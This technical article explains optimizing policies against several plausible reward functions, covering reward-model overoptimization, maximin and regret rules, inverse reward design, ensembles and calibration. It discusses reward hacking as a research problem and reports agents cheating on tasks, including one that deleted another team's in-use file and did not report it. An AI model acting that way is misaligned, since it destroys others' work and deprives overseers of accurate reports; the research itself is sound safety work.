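# Optimizing a policy against a set of plausible reward functions

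## Why optimize against several reward functions

In reinforcement learning, a designer trains an agent to maximize a reward function, which scores a state, an action or a whole answer. The designer intends a higher score to mean a better result, but often gets the function wrong or cannot tell which of several candidates is right. One response is to keep all the candidates and look for behavior that does acceptably under every one. The idea comes from decision theory and operations research, and is now used in training language models.

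### Reward functions, policies and reward models

A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which an agent chooses its actions. Running a policy π produces a sequence of states s and actions a, and each step earns some reward r. The expected return adds up these rewards and averages over chance:

V(π) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + … ]

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. An optimal policy has the highest expected return. For a language model, the formula usually reduces to a single step, in which the model receives a prompt x, writes an answer y and gets one reward r(x, y) for the whole answer.

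A hand-written reward function can seem to work for a long time before it fails. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target and expects it to cross grass and dirt. Her reward function covers grass, dirt and the target, and it matches her intention everywhere she tests the robot. But the function returns an arbitrary number for lava, so a robot that maximizes it may drive straight into lava when it encounters some.

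For open-ended writing hardly anyone can state the rule at all, so developers learn it from people. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the usual procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A neural network, the reward model, then learns to score answers so that the differences between scores predict the picks. Under the common Bradley–Terry model, the probability that an annotator prefers y to y′ is

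1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))).

Equal scores predict a coin flip. A lead of two points predicts that the higher-scoring answer wins about 88% of the time.

The next stage trains the language model to maximize the average reward minus a KL penalty. The penalty is β times the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each answer's probability in the reference model by exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward, and rescales the results to sum to one. The exponential magnifies small errors in the reward. If β is 0.1 and the reward model overrates an answer by half a point relative to a rival, the answer's odds against that rival are multiplied by e⁵, or roughly 150. A simpler method, best-of-n, samples n answers from the unchanged language model and returns the one that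 the reward model scores highest.

### Overoptimization

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when a policy is optimized hard against a learned reward. Tracking true quality throughout training would have required an enormous number of human judgments, so they defined the scores of a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model as the truth. They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred, and trained smaller proxy reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these comparisons. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by reinforcement learning or best-of-n, and checked the gold score along the way.

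As the policy moves away from its starting point, the proxy score, given by the learned reward, keeps rising. The gold score, which represents true quality, rises at first, then flattens and falls. Overoptimization is the stage where the gold score falls while the proxy score continues to rise.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score followed d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning, where a and b are constants that depend on the setup. The best-of-n score peaks at d = a/(2b) and falls back to its starting value at d = a/b. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

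Suppose the proxy score equals true quality plus independent random noise. Choosing the answer with the highest proxy score then partly selects for high noise. If quality and noise are both normally distributed with equal variance, each extra point of proxy score brings half a point of true quality on average. True quality still rises with the proxy score, so this kind of noise cannot explain why the gold curve falls.

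Gao and colleagues expect that most of the decline instead occurs because optimization produces answers unlike those the reward model was trained on, and the patterns it learned don't hold for these answers. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy ends up writing answers so long that the extra words no longer help.

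The length example also provides the best argument for keeping several reward functions. "Longer is better" and "longer is better up to a point" fit those comparisons equally well, so training a single reward model means choosing between them more or less by accident.

The more obvious remedies are larger proxies and more training data. Both helped in the 2022 experiments, although below about 2,000 comparisons the reward models predicted little better than chance. But more data improves results slowly. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. They found that the best achievable gain in gold score rises with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises that square root by about 40%.

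In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the KL penalty acted like early stopping. The policy stopped sooner on the same gold-reward curve rather than reaching a better one, though they caution that this finding may be sensitive to training settings. Their setup also cannot measure the error that arises when the labels people give differ from what they actually want.

Far more capable models still exploit the way they are scored. *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, records how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs. At the other end of the range, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent assigned to free space in a shared build cache deleted a 9,100 MB file that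 another team was still using and finished without filing a report. This failure is broader than drift against a learned reward model, but here too the score did not match what was intended.

### A set in place of a single reward function

Write the candidates as R1, …, Rn. Each one is a reward hypothesis, a reward function that could be the true one. A policy has an expected return under every hypothesis, so its performance is now a vector:

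V(π) = (V₁(π), …, Vₙ(π))

A single reward function ranks all policies from worst to best. Using several reward functions usually doesn't produce a single ranking, because one policy can score higher than another under R1 but lower under R2. Someone has to choose a rule that combines each policy's vector of scores into one number, and the task is then to find the policy with the best number.

Take three equally likely hypotheses and three available policies, with these values:

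| Policy | Value under R1 | Value under R2 | Value under R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 9 | 0 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Maximizing the mean value selects policy A. Maximin selects B, the policy with the highest minimum value. Minimax regret selects C, the policy with the smallest maximum regret. A policy's regret under a hypothesis is the best value achievable under that hypothesis minus the policy's value.

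Maximin and minimax regret are much older than reward models. The statistician Abraham Wald built a general theory of decisions around the worst case in the 1940s. In a 1951 review of that work, Leonard Savage proposed minimizing worst-case regret instead.

### What averaging leaves out

The mean is the natural rule to try first, and it has a property that is easy to miss. Let the reward function R be random, with a probability for each hypothesis, and let R̄ be the average reward function, which gives each state and action its mean reward. A return is a sum, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Hence, for every policy,

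E_R[ V_R(π) ] = E_R E_π[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] = E_π[ Σ γᵗ R̄(sₜ, aₜ) ] = V_R̄(π).

For every policy, the value averaged over the hypothesized reward functions equals the value under the average of those functions, so the same policy maximizes both. Ramachandran and Amir showed this for problems with finitely many states in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) adapts the result to a more general setting.

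The middle step assumes that the agent learns nothing more about R while it acts, so that its path has the same probabilities whichever hypothesis is true. The equality need not hold for an agent that can stop and ask a person, because what it does next depends on the reply.

Without such questions, the spread of the hypotheses has no effect on the chosen policy. If lava is worth +10 under half of the hypotheses and −10 under the other half, its mean reward is zero, and the planner crosses it as readily as lava known to be harmless. In the table, a fourth policy worth 6⅓ under every hypothesis would tie with A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that planning with the mean would have wasted the distribution over reward functions that they had computed for their robot. They planned for the worst case in a sample of reward functions instead.

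Reward models have the same problem. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) train several reward models for the same task (an ensemble) and point out that averaging their scores does not stop a policy from exploiting one faulty member. If one of five models overrates an answer by 10 points, the average still rises by 2, so optimization favors such answers. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026) write in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* that taking the mean amounts to assuming that "no uncertainty matters".

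Decision theory's standard advice is to maximize the mean reward if the probabilities assigned to the reward functions are right and the reward values already reflect how bad the bad outcomes are. Under those conditions, ignoring the spread does no harm. But the probabilities may be wrong, because reward hypotheses come from limited data, and optimization pushes the policy toward situations where the data are sparsest and the probabilities least reliable. The case for caution rests more on this unreliability than on a general dislike of risk.

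The same argument applies to any fixed weighted average of the values. The spread of values can affect the result only if the rule for combining them is nonlinear, though the rule need not be cautious. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) want a policy to behave in varied ways, and they observe that ordinary training on a distribution of reward functions often collapses into average, unspecialized behavior. Their objective samples several answers from the policy and credits it with the best of them under each reward function.

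Suppose two reward functions are equally likely, and each gives 1 to a different answer and 0 to everything else. A policy that always gives the first answer has an average reward of ½ across the two functions, and so does any mixture of the two answers. If the policy instead draws two answers and only the higher reward under each function counts, always giving the first answer still averages ½, but an even mixture averages ¾.

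### Doubt about one reward, or disagreement between people

So far the set has represented uncertainty about which of its members is the one true reward function. It can also represent disagreement among several people who each have their own reward function, none of them mistaken. Policy A has a one-in-three chance of achieving nothing if the set represents uncertainty, but if it represents disagreement, the policy is certain to serve two people very well and give the third nothing.

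More data can reduce uncertainty about which reward function is correct, but if the functions differ because people disagree, more data only describe the disagreement more precisely. Maximin chooses the policy whose lowest value across the set is highest. Under uncertainty, this may sacrifice a great deal to guard against a false hypothesis, whereas under disagreement the lowest value is the policy's value to an actual person.

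Standard training treats conflicting labels as noise around a shared truth, as Halpern and colleagues explain, but the reward model still settles the conflict by a definite rule. Given unlimited comparisons and complete freedom in assigning scores, a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda score, which is the probability that a random annotator prefers an answer to a random alternative. Ranking by Borda score is a voting rule that Jean-Charles de Borda proposed in the 18th century, so developers who use this procedure have adopted a voting rule, even if they didn't mean to. The rule favors answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

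When the reward functions represent different people's preferences, choosing a rule for combining them is a question of fairness. *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (2024) describes a family of rules with one adjustable parameter. At one setting the rule is utilitarian and counts everyone's reward equally; at an extreme it approaches leximin, which puts the worst-off person first. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) defends averaging across types of user, arguing that any other weighting counts some people more than others and would need a strong justification. This is a better argument for the mean than any available when the reward functions are hypotheses about the true reward, since hypotheses have no claim to fair treatment.

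An ensemble of reward models can also fail to reveal disagreement among annotators. Suppose annotators split evenly between two answers, and five reward models are trained on a very large number of their comparisons. All five models will give the two answers nearly equal scores. Because the scores barely differ from model to model, a rule that adds caution only where the models differ will not make the policy more cautious, even though half of the annotators object to whichever answer it gives.

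## Where the set of reward functions comes from

Rules such as maximin start from a given set of reward functions, and an agent can only guard against possibilities in that set. A designer can define the set by stating limits on the reward, or an algorithm can infer a distribution over reward functions from human behavior or a draft reward function. Language model developers more often train several reward models or estimate the uncertainty of a single one.

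### Limits stated by a person

The simplest method needs no data. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, r = w·φ, where φ counts events such as steps on grass and steps on lava, and w holds their weights. A designer who doesn't know the weights can still limit them, for example by saying that a step on grass loses between 1 and 3 points, that a step on lava loses between 0 and 100, and that lava is at least as bad as grass. These limits are linear inequalities, and the weights that satisfy all of them form a polytope, a region with flat sides and corners. If the designer prefers route 1 to route 2, that adds the inequality w·(φ₁ − φ₂) ≥ 0, where φ₁ and φ₂ are the feature counts of the two routes.

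A policy's expected return is also linear in the weights, so its lowest value over the polytope occurs at a corner. In the worst case, a path across four grass cells is worth −12 and a path across one lava cell is worth −100. Twenty weights with independent ranges produce over a million corners, but linear programming finds the worst one without listing them all.

A polytope of reward functions doesn't assign them probabilities, so it works for maximin and minimax regret, but computing a mean requires adding weights. It also depends on the designer having thought of lava.

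The individual weights of a neural network have no meaning, so nobody can state sensible limits for them. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore includes in its set every output layer whose weights lie within a fixed distance of the trained values.

### Inference from demonstrations

Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, the method of Ramachandran and Amir, starts with a prior probability for each reward function and updates it by observing someone act. It assumes that people choose better actions more often, with probability proportional to exp(β × value). The value is the one under the person's true reward function, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. (This β is unrelated to the KL coefficient.)

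Suppose a walker can take a route with 12 steps on dirt or one with 8 steps on grass, and each step on dirt has a reward of −1. Under one hypothesis, each step on grass also has a reward of −1, so the dirt route totals −12 and the grass route −8. Under another, each step on grass has a reward of −2, so the grass route totals −16. With β = 0.5, the walker takes the dirt route with probability 12% under the first hypothesis and 88% under the second. If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, seeing the walker take the dirt route once raises the probability of the second to 88%, and seeing it twice raises it to 98%.

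The output is a full probability distribution, so any rule for combining hypotheses can use it. But the method has to solve a planning problem for every reward function it considers, and it needs competent demonstrators and a correct model of human error. If the walker avoids grass out of habit, the algorithm will wrongly infer a preference. Demonstrations also provide no information about situations that never came up. On a map without lava, every lava weight fits the walk equally well.

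### Inverse reward design

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a reward function that someone has written down. Their engineer had certain maps in mind when she wrote hers. The function is good evidence of what she wants on those maps, and weak evidence about anything else. Inverse reward design turns this idea into a calculation:

1. Take the written reward function, called the proxy, and the environment for which the engineer designed it.
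2. Work out how an agent maximizing the proxy would behave there, and record the average feature counts φ̃ of that behavior.
3. For each candidate true reward w, compute how much that behavior is worth, w·φ̃.
4. Assume that the engineer tends to write proxies that lead to good behavior: P(proxy | w) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃).
5. Apply Bayes' rule: P(w | proxy) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w·φ̃) / Z(w).

Z(w) sums the same exponential over all the proxies the engineer could have written. Without it, a candidate that gave 100 points to every route would look very plausible, because the observed behavior would score highly under that candidate. Dividing by Z(w) removes this advantage, since every other proxy's behavior would score just as highly.

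Computing Z(w) exactly requires solving a planning problem for every possible proxy, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try two approximations. The first uses a random sample of proxies. The second treats the proxy as if the engineer had given β demonstrations with average feature counts φ̃, and then runs ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. β is larger when the robot's model treats the engineer as a more reliable designer.

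The method needs no special rule for lava. No route on the training map touches lava, so the lava count is zero whichever proxy she wrote. The lava weight is therefore multiplied by zero in both the exponential and Z(w). If the prior treats the weights as independent, the lava weight keeps its prior distribution, even though her function gives lava a specific weight.

The researchers tested this on Lavaland, a set of small grid maps where a robot should reach a target quickly, stay off the grass and avoid lava. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. The main measure was the share of runs in which the robot entered lava. One robot maximized the proxy. The others sampled reward functions from the posterior, gave the samples a common reference point, and planned for the worst of them at each step.

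In the two simpler versions, the robot had ready-made terrain features. One version only added lava at test time. The other gave the robot two sensors that agreed everywhere in training, but on the test map one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. A robot that followed the proxy could be drawn to the lava. Under the posterior, relying on either sensor was equally plausible, so the cautious robot went to the target that both sensors confirmed. In both versions, robots using inverse reward design entered lava less often than the robot that followed the proxy literally.

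The harder versions had no lava feature, only 50 noisy measurements for each cell, and the designer had forgotten that lava might exist. When she fitted a linear reward to 1,000 measured examples of dirt, grass and target, inverse reward design again kept the robot away from lava. But every method did worse when she first ran a classifier that labeled each cell as dirt, grass or target. The classifier could label lava as target before the reward function was applied, and inference over rewards then struggles to tell the two apart.

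Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that their robot also avoids unfamiliar good things, "like a giant pot of gold". The posterior over any new object's reward includes very low values, so a robot that plans for the worst case avoids all new objects. They expected that asking the designer more questions would solve this problem.

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) tests a system of this kind on 12 × 12 grid maps. The agent groups the maps it encounters into batches. For each batch, it selects a few candidate reward functions that should reduce its uncertainty the most when a person chooses between them. The person then picks the candidate that produces the best behavior on each map. These answers update the posterior, which carries over to the next batch, so terrain missing from the first maps can still get an informed weight. The agent plans cautiously in the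 meantime. On these small maps, Liampas found that the system learned the intended reward more efficiently and accurately than earlier methods that used a single training environment. However, the method takes up a person's time because each question must be answered separately for every map in the batch.

### Ensembles of reward models

Planning over every candidate reward function is impractical for a language model, but training several reward models is feasible. Reward models can differ even when they are trained in the same way. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan, 2025) trained ten on the same comparisons with the same settings, then used each to score the same answer about who created Superman. The scores varied widely, though some of that variation may come from the arbitrary constant each model adds to its scores. The paper attributes the differences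 mainly to small preference datasets and randomness in short training runs.

In an ensemble, each of these models is one reward hypothesis. The members can differ in their random seed, their training comparisons or the pretrained language model they start from. To save money, developers can share one large network among the members and vary only small parts of it. *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes three designs. Let M be the number of parameters in the language model, L the number in an output layer and A the number in a low-rank adapter, a small set of trainable matrices added to a large network. The third column below assumes ten members, with M = 7 billion, L = 4,096 and A = 8 million.

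| Design with k members | Parameters | Total for ten members | What can differ between members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate models | k(M + L) | 70 billion | Everything |
| Low-rank adapters | M + kL + kA | 7.08 billion | Output layer and small changes throughout the network |
| Output layers only | M + kL | 7.00004 billion | Output layer |

Adapters require more computing than these totals suggest. Each adapter changes the network's internal computation, so scoring an answer with ten adapters takes ten passes through the network, whereas ten output layers can share one pass.

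Zhang and colleagues warn that sharing the whole network may limit how much the members differ. Their results slightly favor adapters. On MT-Bench, a test with two-turn conversations, policies trained against three-member ensembles scored 4.35 (±0.12) with adapters and 4.20 (±0.10) with output layers alone. The adapters worked well only after the researchers trained the shared network to predict rewards. They could not use three separate models in reinforcement learning because that required loading all three at once.

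A set of reward models that takes little compute is useful only if its members disagree where they are likely to be wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022) ran an early test of this in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned copies of one pretrained language model to judge summaries, mostly of Reddit posts. Each copy started with a new random output layer and trained on its own random half of the comparisons. The researchers then used disagreement between the copies to decide which comparisons to label next. With 4,096 labels, this worked no better than choosing comparisons at random.

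To find out why, they trained a reward model on all the human data and treated its predictions as the truth, which gave them the exact probability behind every label. They could then check whether the ensemble disagreed most where it was most wrong. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was about 0.25 with 3 members and peaked at 0.36 with 42, so disagreement explained at most about 13% of the variation in error. Training the members on different samples of the data helped slightly, but the improvement was not statistically significant.

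Yet the ensemble's overall predictions were well calibrated. Of all the choices a well-calibrated model predicts with 80% confidence, about 80% turn out right. This is compatible with the weak correlation, because a prediction near 50% may mean either that people are split or that the model lacks information, and calibration alone does not separate the two. Only the model's lack of information should widen the set of reward hypotheses.

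Gleave and Irving suspect that the members were too similar because they all came from one pretrained model. Staying close to that model reduces the number of human labels needed, but it also limits how much the members can differ. They suggest pretraining several smaller language models instead. Separate pretraining runs do produce more useful variety, but they require training each language model from scratch.

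### A Bayesian last layer

Estimates of spread from a small ensemble are also imprecise. For normally distributed scores, Hahami and colleagues give the relative error of the estimated variance as √(2/(K − 1)) for K members, which is 71% for five members and 32% for twenty.

A Bayesian last layer avoids this sampling error by calculating the variance directly. It keeps one network fixed and treats only the output layer as uncertain. The network turns each answer into a vector z, and the output layer gives it the reward θ·z. Training finds the best weights, θ̂. A technique called the Laplace approximation then fits a normal distribution around θ̂, making it narrow in directions where moving the weights would quickly spoil the fit to the data. The reward of an answer becomes a normal distribution with

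mean = θ̂·z and variance = zᵀH⁻¹z,

H = λI + Σᵢ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)(zᵢ⁺ − zᵢ⁻)ᵀ.

Here zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ represent the preferred and rejected answers in comparison i, pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the preferred answer, and λ is the strength of the prior.

For example, suppose a network has two features and λ = 1. The two answers in each of 1,000 comparisons differ by one unit in the first feature and not at all in the second, and each pᵢ is near one half. The diagonal entries of H are then about 251 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The reward added by one unit of a feature has a standard deviation of about 0.06 for the first feature and 1 for the second. The variance is largest along directions that the training data never tested, where a cautious policy most needs to account for uncertainty in the reward.

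The method adds little computation, just one matrix–vector product per answer on top of the usual pass through the network. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to an already trained reward model, whose output layer has about 512 parameters, without changing how the model is trained. Sampling θ from the fitted distribution then gives a planner as many reward hypotheses as it needs.

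The output layer can also be used with the bounded set described earlier. In some forms of reinforcement learning, the policy gives several answers to a prompt, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* considers whether a different output layer would move an answer to the other side of that average. The test uses the worst case in the set if the set is bounded, and the probability of a reversal if there is a Bayesian posterior. Using only the posterior mean is the same as ordinary training, because averaging the reward functions discards their spread.

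The main weakness is that every hypothesis depends on the same fixed features. If the network gives the same vector to a careful answer and one that merely sounds careful, every θ scores them equally, and the calculated uncertainty about the difference between them is zero. The terrain classifier in Lavaland caused a similar problem.

### How well calibrated the uncertainty is

*RewardUQ* (2026), by researchers at ETH Zurich, compares four methods of giving each answer an interval of plausible rewards: 20 small output networks on one frozen model, 8 low-rank adapters, a Bayesian last layer, and 20 random dropout masks, each of which switches off a different part of a network. The researchers trained with datasets of about 62,000 to 273,000 comparisons and tested on RewardBench, a standard collection of answer pairs. A choice between two answers counts as confident if their intervals do not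 overlap. Methods rank higher if they are often confident and right but seldom confident and wrong.

The Bayesian last layer ranked highest in most settings, but the output networks beat it after training on UltraFeedback, one of the three datasets. The starting model made a bigger difference. Both methods keep the starting model frozen, and they did much better when it had already been fine-tuned on about 26 million preference pairs. On a general-purpose language model, adapters and dropout did better. Most earlier studies started from general-purpose models, which may explain some of their disappointing results.

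Predicted probabilities usually differed from observed frequencies by less than 0.10 on average, and the error in the interval bounds was usually below 0.04. These low errors are partly due to selection, because the researchers had already rejected settings with poor calibration on held-out training data. Their measure for bounds also penalizes only intervals that are too narrow, so a method that always gave an interval from 0% to 100% would get a perfect score. They therefore need the separate ranking for useful confidence.

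The scale of the uncertainty is also partly a choice. The intervals extend two standard deviations either side of the mean for the output networks and dropout, but only half a standard deviation for the Bayesian last layer. A penalty tuned to one method's standard deviation can therefore be far too strong or too weak for another's. Using a large model did not ensure accurate bounds either. Their error rose sharply for the output networks on a general-purpose model with 32 billion parameters.

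More importantly, RewardBench contains a fixed set of answers, while a policy in training keeps moving toward answers unlike those the reward model has seen. The researchers left out reinforcement learning to study the uncertainty estimates in isolation. They also did not repeat the 2022 test that compared disagreement with a known truth. Their results show that several low-compute methods can be reasonably calibrated on familiar kinds of text, but they do not overturn Gleave and Irving's finding.

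Some of the trouble may start with the labels. Hahami and colleagues point out that Bradley–Terry training labels a preference held with 51% confidence the same as one held with 99%. They recommend keeping the annotators' confidence and training with the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome.

### Averaging the weights loses the spread

Some developers train several reward models and then merge them into one. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) fine-tunes several models from one pretrained network and averages their weights. Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network stay close enough that merging two gives a model at least as accurate as the two are on average, whereas averaging the weights of unrelated networks would normally produce a useless model. To make the models differ, *WARM* varies the data order, learning rate and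 dropout rate, and starts fine-tuning from different checkpoints of the same earlier training run.

The merged model takes no more compute to run than a single reward model. On summarization, a policy trained with it won 79.4% of comparisons against a policy trained with an ordinary reward model, as scored by a preference oracle. Merging also reduced the memorization of wrong labels, while averaging the models' scores preserved it. Each run memorizes wrong labels differently, and averaging the weights tends to keep what the runs have in common.

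But a merged model gives each answer only one score, so it hides disagreement between the members, much as averaging their scores does. For output layers on a shared frozen network the match is exact:

((θ₁ + … + θₖ)/k)·z = (θ₁·z + … + θₖ·z)/k.

For whole networks, averaging the weights only approximates averaging the outputs, so a merged model can still be more robust to wrong labels than an ensemble. Either way, merging leaves a single model, and the variance and minimum across the members are no longer available. Merging can improve one reward hypothesis, but a developer who wants to optimize against a set has to keep the separate models.

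The same is true of newer merging methods. *UMM-RM* (Fu and Xue, 2026) copies parts of a network into eight "experts", trains them together and merges them into one reward model. In most of their tests with a 1.1-billion-parameter model, policies trained against the merged model reached higher gold scores than policies trained with WARM or with four-member ensembles. The gold scores still fell after their peak. The best version also picked the preferred answer only 58% to 61% of the time on three test sets, so its single score still contained a lot of error. Fu and Xue note that ensembles and weight averaging both remain vulnerable when their members share biases.

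### The set must contain something close to the truth

Every method in this section can produce a set that misses the true reward function. Caution within the set then guarantees nothing. Suppose one member stays within ε of the true reward for every state and action that the policy reaches. The expected returns under the two can differ by at most ε + γε + γ²ε + … = ε/(1 − γ), so

V_true(π) ≥ minᵢ Vᵢ(π) − ε/(1 − γ).

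With ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 1 point. Policy B is worth 4 under all three hypotheses in the running example, so it is worth at least 3 under the true reward function. If no reward function in the set is close to the true one, the true one could be a fourth function under which B is worth −20. For a language model that earns one reward per answer, the error is at most ε. But this bound has to hold for the answers that the optimized policy writes, which may be very different from those in the training comparisons.

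Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their prior must likewise give some probability to a reasonable approximation of the true reward. Their candidates are all weighted sums of features. If Lavaland described terrain by its red, green and blue values, probably no weighted sum of those three numbers would represent the true reward well. More data would not help, because Bayes' rule can never raise a probability of zero. The posterior would increasingly concentrate on whichever wrong candidate fits best.

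## Giving the reward functions a common zero and scale

Rules such as maximin compare values from different reward functions, but each function's zero and unit are partly arbitrary. As a result, an agent can choose poorly even when its set contains the true reward function. Adding 5 to the value of every policy, or multiplying every value by 4, does not change the ranking of policies, so an agent with a single reward function still chooses the same policy. When an agent has several reward functions, making the same change to just one of them can alter which policy it chooses.

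Two reward functions can give different rewards at every step and still differ only in their zero. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) examines transformations of a reward function that preserve its optimal policies. One of them, potential shaping, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from state s to state s′, where Φ can assign any number to each state. Over an endless run with γ below 1, the discounted sum of these terms is −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the starting state, so every policy's value shifts by the same amount.

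Adding a constant to the reward at every step is riskier because it can change which policy is best. If a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches its target, adding 2 points per step makes it gain 1 point for every step it spends wandering. The constant is harmless only when all runs have the same length.

### Which rules depend on the zero and the unit

In the running example, changing R3 alone has these effects on the three rules:

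| Change to R3 | Mean chooses | Maximin chooses | Minimax regret chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | A | B | C |
| Add 5 for every policy | A | C | C |
| Add 8 for every policy | A | A | C |
| Multiply by 4 | B | C | B |

Adding 5 to R3 raises every policy's mean by 5/3, so their order stays the same. The regrets don't change either, because the best value under R3 also rises by 5. But adding a constant can change which policy maximin picks. Adding 5 makes C worth 7 under all three hypotheses, so its minimum exceeds B's. Adding 8 instead makes A's lowest value 8, and maximin picks A.

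Rescaling affects all three rules. Multiplying R3 by 4 raises B's value under R3 to 16. B's mean rises to 8, compared with 7⅓ for C and 6⅓ for A. The largest regrets become 16 for A, 8 for C and 6 for B.

Multiplying all three hypotheses by the same number would change none of these choices. It could change the result of a rule that subtracts a fixed multiple of the variance across hypotheses, because variance grows with the square of the scale. Such a rule also depends on each hypothesis's zero. Policy B has no variance in the original example, but adding 5 to R3 raises it to 5.6, more than A's 4.7.

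If one reward function is shifted down far enough, the others no longer affect which policy maximin picks. If we subtract 100 from R3, for example, maximin picks the best policy under R3. Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, study the same problem with states of the world in place of reward functions. In their example, one act yields 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, and another yields 1 and 10. If the only possible payoffs are 0 and 1 in the first state, and 10, 20 and 25 in the second, maximin depends only on the first state. It therefore picks the second act, which yields 1 more in the first state but 10 less in the second.

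The usual justification for maximin, John Milnor's 1954 proof that a short list of axioms singles it out, also fails here. Puppe and Schlag show that when the payoff ranges don't overlap, a rule that ignores the bad state satisfies the same axioms. Minimax regret also requires payoffs to be comparable across states, even though it uses only differences within each state. Weighing a regret of 1 in the first state against a regret of 10 in the second makes sense only if a point means the same in both.

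### The free constant in learned reward models

A reward model trained on comparisons has an arbitrary zero for every prompt. Bradley–Terry predictions depend only on differences between scores, so adding a constant C(x) to the scores of all answers to prompt x does not change the predictions. Therefore, no amount of comparison data can determine C(x).

Adding a constant C(x) to all of a single reward model's scores for a prompt x doesn't change which answer best-of-n picks. It also leaves the optimal KL-penalized policy unchanged, because exp(C(x)/β) multiplies the weight of every answer equally. Averaging the scores of several models is safe too, because their constants shift every answer's average by the same amount. But *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal et al., 2023) points out that a minimum or median across models is meaningless if each model has a different C(x).

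Suppose one model gives two answers scores of 2 and 0, and a second model gives them 5 and 6. The answers' lower scores are 2 and 0 respectively, so the first answer wins under maximin. Subtracting 6 from both of the second model's scores leaves its predictions unchanged, but the answers' lower scores become −1 and 0, so the second answer wins.

To pin the constant, Eisenstein and colleagues add a penalty to reward model training, which then maximizes

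E[ log P(y⁺ beats y⁻ | x) ] − η E[ (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² ].

Here y⁺ is the preferred answer, y⁻ is the rejected one and η is a small positive number. The first term depends only on the difference between the two scores, and the second only on their sum. A flexible model can keep the difference and center the two scores on zero. In the example, the first model's scores become 1 and −1, and the second model's become −0.5 and 0.5. The first answer's lower score is −0.5 and the second answer's is −1, so the first answer ranks higher, whatever constants the models' scores included before.

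The penalty sets the common zero at the average quality of the compared answers. It has to stay small because one prompt may appear in several comparisons. If annotators compared answer 1 with answer 2, and answer 2 with answer 3, making the scores in each pair sum to zero would force answers 1 and 3 to have the same score. The centering must also carry over to prompts outside the training data. Reward models trained on ratings of individual answers don't have this free constant, so they don't need the penalty.

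### Subtracting a reference value

Another remedy is to measure every policy against a common reference point. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues needed one for their worst-case planner, because shifting all the features by a constant could change its route. In an appendix, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare three options:

| Reference point | What counts as zero under every hypothesis | Effect on the robot |
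|---|---|---|
| Initial state | The features of the starting state | It tends to stay put when the hypotheses disagree strongly |
| Training feature counts | The average behavior φ̃ on the training map | It falls back on routes like those from training |
| Log-normalizer | A level computed from all possible routes | It favors routes that compare well with the alternatives under every hypothesis |

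The log-normalizer for weights wᵢ is cᵢ = log Σ exp(wᵢ·φ(ξ)), where the sum covers every possible route ξ. Subtracting it from a route's reward gives the log-probability that a roughly optimal walker with those weights would take that route. The log-normalizer is a smooth version of the maximum reward over routes, so when a few routes are far better than the rest, subtracting it gives nearly the same result as measuring regret.

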